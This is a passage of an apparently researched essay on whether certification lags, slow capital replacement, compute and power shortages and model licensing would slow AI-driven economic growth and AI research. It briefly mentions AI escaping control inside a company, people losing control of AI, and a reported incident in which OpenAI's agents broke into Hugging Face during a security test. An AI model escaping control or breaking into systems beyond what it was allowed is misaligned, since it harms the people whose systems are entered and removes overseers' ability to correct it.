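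A later essay in the series covers the case where owners also choose the best production methods for a world with almost free labour. Factories would no longer need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. In some industries, methods from as early as 1947 would become attractive again because they used more labour and less equipment. With these changes, output would double in four to eight months.

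The reoptimised calculation depends on two assumptions about the brakes. The first is that regulation takes no time and builders work at the fastest pace anyone has demonstrated, such as the 168 days it took to build Tesla's Shanghai factory. The second is that manufacturers can make equipment cheaper by making it less durable, though how far they could go is less certain. The calculation shows what current technology would physically allow without regulatory approval, and does not predict that governments would stop requiring it. It also assumes the complete automation of labour, which supporters of slow diffusion doubt.

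### Why fast growth weakens the replacement brake

The assumption about less durable equipment is economically sound, because long-lived machines make sense when money grows slowly. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar that a machine will earn in 20 years is worth 38 cents today. If an owner could double any sum in a year by building more machines, that dollar would be worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent today.

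At 5% interest, a machine that earns $1 a year for 30 years is worth about three and a half times as much as one that earns $1 a year for five. If investors could double their money every year, the durable machine would be worth only 3% more. Nobody would pay much extra for steel and engineering that kept a machine running into its second decade, so manufacturers would build cheap machines and replace them often.

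Growth also reduces the share of equipment that is old. If the stock of machines doubled every year, those in use today would make up about 3% of it after five years, even if nobody scrapped any. High interest rates give owners a reason to keep old machines, as happened with American cars, but this hardly matters once those machines are such a small part of the total.

All of this applies only after fast growth has begun. At growth rates of 2% to 4%, owners still buy durable machines and keep them for decades. Slow capital turnover is therefore the strongest brake at the start of an economic takeoff, when it could do the most to prevent one, but it loses most of its effect if the takeoff happens anyway.

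### Putting the lag back in

By contrast, the faster an economy grows, the more it loses by waiting for certification. The essays on industrial growth include a simple equation for construction delays that can also describe any delay between making a machine and using it.

Let K be the stock of working machines. They produce new machines at a rate r per year, but each new machine has to wait τ years before it can start work. The machines that start work today are therefore those that the smaller stock of τ years ago produced. If the stock grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller then by a factor of e^(−gτ), which gives

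g = r × e^(−gτ).

The unknown g appears on both sides, so a computer has to find it by trial and error. With r = 1 per year, the results are:

| Lag, τ | Growth rate, g | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 per year | 0.7 years |
| 1 year | 0.57 per year | 1.2 years |
| 5 years | 0.27 per year | 2.6 years |
| 10 years | 0.17 per year | 4.0 years |

A five-year lag cuts the fast economy's growth rate by almost three quarters, but output would still rise by about 30% a year. That would be unprecedented, and it is roughly where economists start to call growth explosive. In a slower economy, with r at 0.05, the same lag would reduce growth only from 5% to about 4.1% a year.

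The equation also shows that shortening the wait would become more valuable than improving the machines. Starting from a five-year lag, doubling r would cut the doubling time from 2.6 years to 2.0, while halving the lag would cut it to 1.8.

The equation leaves out wear, consumption and differences between industries. Its most important simplification for judging certification is that every machine has to wait. Type certification covers a whole design, so a five-year approval delays the start of growth by five years but barely changes the growth rate afterwards. The equation better fits approvals that each new site needs, such as permits for mines and power stations. Even there, a company that gets its permit before it buys steel loses time but has little capital sitting idle.

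The effect on growth also depends on which machines are delayed. Airliners and hospital scanners contribute little to making more machines, so slow approval of AI in medicine and aviation could deprive patients and passengers of large benefits without slowing industrial growth much. Delays in approving factories, mines and power supplies would slow growth far more. Nuclear plants face some of the longest approvals, but a country in a hurry could build gas or solar power instead. By the essays' calculations, however, both solar with storage and nuclear power would support slower growth than fossil fuels do.

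### How Epoch AI's model treats delays

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, has built a model that tries to include both AI progress and some of the economy's resistance to it. *GATE* (2025) describes a loop in which spending on computing power makes AI more capable, capable AI takes over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Tasks are complements, as in the other models. Epoch AI's default value corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, though it applies only to tasks that labour does.

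In GATE, expanding the capital stock quickly costs extra. If K is the existing stock and a firm adds an amount I in a year, the cost is

I + a × I² / (2K),

where a sets how severe the penalty is. With a at 1 year, a value chosen here for illustration, increasing the stock by 10% in a year would cost 5% more than the price of the machines, and doubling it would cost 50% more. Extra cost is a different kind of obstacle from a certification lag, because an investor who expects large enough profits can simply pay it. No amount of money makes a two-year trial finish in a month.

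GATE's users can also choose whether displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave work permanently. These two options correspond roughly to the two columns of the weak-link table. Other settings make investors unsure how much AI will be able to automate, or make companies underinvest in research because competitors share the benefits.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the default model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth reaches 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, even if the model assumes that displaced workers cannot move, investors are uncertain and too little research is done. They had expected these obstacles to slow growth more.

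GATE is good evidence that moderate weak links and investment costs alone don't rule out very fast growth, but it doesn't test certification or slow capital replacement. In the model, a task counts as automated when AI becomes capable of it, whether or not anybody has permission to use AI for it. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge the criticism that GATE doesn't explicitly include the diffusion of technology or the robots needed for manual work. Its default settings also gave growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely, and implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. They conclude that nobody should be very confident either that explosive growth is impossible or that it is certain.

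### What growth and productivity figures show so far

The American economy has grown strongly in 2026, but not as fast as the faster growth models predict. The government's revised estimate, published in November, put third-quarter GDP growth at an annual rate of 4.3%. Part of that came from investment in data centres and other AI infrastructure, which counts as output when companies build it, before AI makes any other industry more productive.

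Productivity is a better measure of what AI does once it is in use. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is above the 1.6% average that ITIF gives for the period since 2007, but below the 2.3% a year that was typical before then.

These figures fit the slow-diffusion case. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that the writer Derek Thompson accepts their economic argument, citing average growth and unemployment below 5%, though he disagrees with them about AI's dangers. The figures also fit the first stage of much faster change. Korinek and colleagues point out that muted effects so far could mean either that AI will change little or that a more extreme scenario has only just begun. Their three scenarios diverge mainly after 2027. Axios' *New research sketches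 out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on.

Current figures give very little evidence about the brakes. By mid-2026 generative AI had saved only about 2% of working hours, so AI had not yet taken over most of the desk work that needs no certified machine. The effect of the brakes should become visible when that work starts to run out. Spending would then shift towards goods and services that AI had not improved, and pay would rise for the people who produce them, a pattern that economists call Baumol's cost disease. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, wages in cognitive jobs in 2030 are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in all other jobs are 34% higher.

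A gap like that would not show how much of the delay came from regulators, because a shortage of capable robots would also produce it. Comparing physical jobs with each other would be more informative. For example, robots might become good enough to do both cleaning and nursing but need approval only for nursing. If wages then kept rising only in nursing, certification would be a likely cause.

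## Would the brakes slow the growth of AI capability?

An aviation regulator can keep AI out of the cockpit for years without delaying the next AI model. Companies develop their models in data centres, where they need no type certificate and can run most experiments without permission. They can also use a new model in their own research as soon as it works.

Their equipment turns over quickly too. Data centre owners replace servers after five or six years, and newer chips often make older ones uneconomic sooner. Rice (2026), in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity*, modelled an economy that uses both AI hardware and conventional capital. When something pushes the stock of AI hardware away from its long-run level, half the gap closes in about 21 months and three quarters of it in about three and a half years. Conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust.

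Neither brake acts directly on AI research, but they could slow it indirectly by depriving AI companies of revenue, data from real-world use, or the factories and power supplies behind their data centres. How much that matters depends on what is making AI better.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees, studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

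METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Progress on messier work may therefore be slower.

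METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But METR does not seem to have been seeking this result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

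Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than double the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why in three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add. Suppose that compute grows at rate c and efficiency at rate a. To double the total without faster growth in compute, efficiency has to grow at 2(c + a) − c, or c + 2a. If the two rates started out equal, that is three times the old rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
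2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by a factor of four to nine.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. To sustain the faster pace for months, labour has to rise further, perhaps tenfold in all.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure, but people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Kwa, a METR researcher, also cautions that writing more code may not speed up research by the same amount when other work is the bottleneck. If half of a researcher's time goes to work that AI doesn't help with, instant coding would at most double the number of finished projects.

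### What forecasters make of it

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) describes research as a set of tasks that cannot substitute for one another. When AI takes over a fraction f of them, the human researchers move to the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much labour, or ten times as much at 90% automation. Under Cotra's square-root rule, that would make research about three times as fast. The remaining human tasks limit the pace of research, as weak links do in the economy as a whole.

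Newer forecasts are much earlier. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as fully automating coding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimate from METR's findings that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. The forecasters now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

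AI Futures Project's methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, but several of the methods depend on the same few months of data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published a year earlier, put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model did.

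In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues that METR's findings strongly suggest AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He sees them as weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion, in which progress then keeps accelerating even if companies get no more computing power. That would require each improvement in AI to produce enough extra research to bring about the next one more quickly. METR's findings count against the view that extra research labour is almost useless without extra compute. They do not test Davidson's more moderate worry that a shortage of compute for experiments could cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

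Other forecasters are more cautious. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, the real tasks that AI could finish 80% of the time were 33 times shorter than projected, and at Google they were 41 times shorter. If Naam is right, the main limit on AI research is that AI still struggles with long, untidy projects, which is not a result of regulation.

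### Lost revenue

AI companies pay for compute with revenue and with money from investors who expect revenue later. If certification keeps AI out of aircraft, hospitals and power stations, the companies earn less and may train smaller models.

So far the brakes have not held the frontier AI companies back much. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that these companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 that Todd covers. Nearly all of this revenue came from software running on existing computers.

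Growth of this kind could continue for several more years. Wages for work that Americans could do from home come to about a quarter of national income, or roughly $7 trillion a year. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were on course for $725 billion of capital spending that year, up 77%. If a tenth of those wages went to AI companies instead, this would roughly cover that spending. But if the spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would match the whole $7 trillion by about 2030. AI companies would then need customers in the physical economy, and the brakes would start to limit how much compute they could afford.

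A loss of revenue would slow research less than proportionally. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an illustrative model in which research speed rises with the square root of research compute, and compute doubles every six months. If the brakes cut companies' compute by a third, research would be about 18% slower at any given time, and the companies would reach each level of compute three and a half months late.

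The short life of chips makes a sudden loss of funding more damaging to AI development. A company whose servers last five years has to replace about a fifth of them every year to keep its capacity constant, whereas an airline that stops buying aircraft can fly its old ones for a decade. Rice also calculates that a two-percentage-point tax on compute would reduce the long-run stock of AI hardware by about a fifth. If investors decided that AI would stay out of the physical economy and cut funding, they could therefore slow AI research years before the software market was full. In November 2026 Reuters attributed a sharp fall in technology shares partly to doubts about the returns on AI spending.

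### Lost experience

Waymo's cars had to drive on real roads to improve, and the same is probably true of AI that flies aircraft or examines patients. Without permission to operate, developers can't collect the data that would make such systems reliable.

AI research needs different data. An AI system can write a program, run it and see whether it works, all inside a data centre, and the company's own researchers constantly supply harder problems. Office workers and programmers supply more through ordinary use. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano argues that even an AI system trained entirely inside a data centre could become so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it.

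According to Naam's figures, AI does much worse on real projects than on benchmarks, which suggests that experience of real work still matters. But those projects are at AI companies, where AI can practise without a licence. Robots can also practise in factories and homes. Even Erdil, who is cautious about an intelligence explosion, expects AI to control robots well enough in 2027 to fold laundry at about human speed. The brakes are therefore likely to leave AI weak at regulated physical jobs without making it much worse at improving itself.

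### Chip factories, grid connections and permits

Data centres depend on facilities that are slow to build and sometimes need approval. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. American power projects completed in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection about five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026. The agency says delayed grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting growth.

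Companies can sometimes avoid the wait for grid power. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI brought in gas turbines and ran some of them for about a year before the county issued an air permit in July 2025. Other solutions still need approval from slow regulators. In September 2024, Constellation agreed to restart a closed reactor at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft, with the restart planned for 2028.

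If these shortages cut the growth of research compute from fourfold to twofold a year, companies would have a quarter as much compute after two years as they would otherwise have had. Under Gan's square-root relationship between compute and research speed, their research would go half as fast. This slowdown is much larger than the one from lost revenue in the earlier example. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) already expected slower growth in training compute to delay progress, before allowing for AI's help with research.

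Whether permits and construction times slow the growth of AI capability depends on when AI fully automates coding. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that AI could go from that point to outperforming top experts at nearly every mental task in a year and a half. A chip factory takes about three times as long to build. If that transition starts in 2027, it will run mostly on chips and power stations that already exist or are nearly finished, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the following 12 months. If it starts in the 2030s, permits and construction times will have had years to limit the supply of compute.

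### What Yudkowsky, Christiano and Kokotajlo expected

People have argued for years about whether the economy would change noticeably before very powerful AI arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky later debated Paul Christiano, and forecasters still use Christiano's economic definition of a slow takeoff.

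Yudkowsky expected regulation and other obstacles to keep AI's economic effects small until very late. They have been small so far. American productivity was still growing at an ordinary rate when METR found that progress at Anthropic was twice as fast as before. Regulation only partly explains the small effects, because AI has also saved little time in desk work that needs no regulatory approval.

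Christiano expected AI to change the economy visibly before it became powerful enough to double output in a year. Weaker AI that could raise growth to perhaps 50% would come first, probably by years. AI has improved step by step, and companies have earned a great deal from the early versions, but world output is growing far too slowly to double in four years. In November 2026 Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. If it arrived that soon, the years of very fast growth he expected would not have come first.

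Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic output is a poor measure of takeoff, because people could lose the ability to control AI before growth speeds up. The last two years support the point about measurement, since someone who followed only economic growth in 2026 would have missed the acceleration at Anthropic. This doesn't show that a loss of control is near, and Kokotajlo's own forecasts have been too fast on the whole. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and by July they put it at about 75%.

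### A weaker warning and more time

When AI capability advances quickly but deployment is slow, GDP growth is a poor warning sign. AI companies employ so few people that their research could go ten times as fast with almost no immediate effect on GDP, and an AI pilot, however skilled, adds nothing to output until it is certified. A government that plans to act when growth reaches 5% may therefore act long after AI companies have automated their research.

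Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking the automation of AI research directly, and suggest that planners revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of it. But the companies hold the data, and METR's experience shows how little of it the public may see. Even people with access can disagree about whether a warning threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

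The same gap between capability and use delays the point at which physical systems depend on AI. If a model turns out to be dangerous today, its maker can withdraw it and aircraft will still fly. Once AI runs cockpits, wards and control rooms, and the people who did that work have left, withdrawing a model could cost lives. Slow replacement also gives engineers time to find faults while most equipment still works without AI.

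The brakes give people time to prepare for AI accidents in hospitals and for the loss of jobs such as pilot or nurse, but almost no time to prepare for AI that escapes control inside an AI company or attacks computers over the internet. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, as METR reported the following month. The delay could also make later change more abrupt, because the systems that finally win approval will be much more capable than the ones companies could have introduced gradually.

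### Is approval coming to the models themselves?

A regulator could slow the growth of AI capability much more directly by requiring approval for frontier models. The United States has moved some way towards this. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

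Access before release does little to slow research, since a company can keep using an unreleased model internally. Dario Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would limit that internal use by making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. It also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training.

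| Approval or wait | Length | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| US government access to a top model | Up to 30 days | Before each release |
| Amodei's proposed wait | 60 to 90 days | Before each much stronger model helps with research |
| FDA clearance of UpDoc's insulin software | 85 days | Once, apart from later major changes |
| NRC approval of Limerick's digital controls | 39 months | Once for the plant |
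| FAA certification of a new aircraft type | 5 to 9 years | Once per design |

Amodei's wait is about as long as UpDoc's review and far shorter than aircraft certification. But an aircraft maker can sell a certified design for decades, whereas an AI company would have to wait again for every generation of model. Suppose a company builds a much stronger model every six months and needs each one to build the next. A 90-day wait would stretch each generation to nine months and slow progress by a third. If AI research sped up until a generation took three months, the same wait would halve the pace. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

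Gan analyses stricter rules suggested by the AI Futures Project. One would make AI companies do their research with models at least nine months old. Another would cap the risk of an existential catastrophe at 1% per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. In Gan's model, if compute quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late can repeat its original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety research.

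The cap resembles the failure limits in aviation but is far looser. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times the hourly limit for any one kind of catastrophic failure on an airliner, and the possible harm is far greater. A company also couldn't show from experience that it met the cap. By the 3/n rule, it would need 300 months, or 25 years, without a catastrophe, and it would replace its models dozens of times in that period. Assessors would have to rely on tests and on arguments about how a model works, as aviation regulators do with software, but those regulators don't yet know how to certify neural networks like these.
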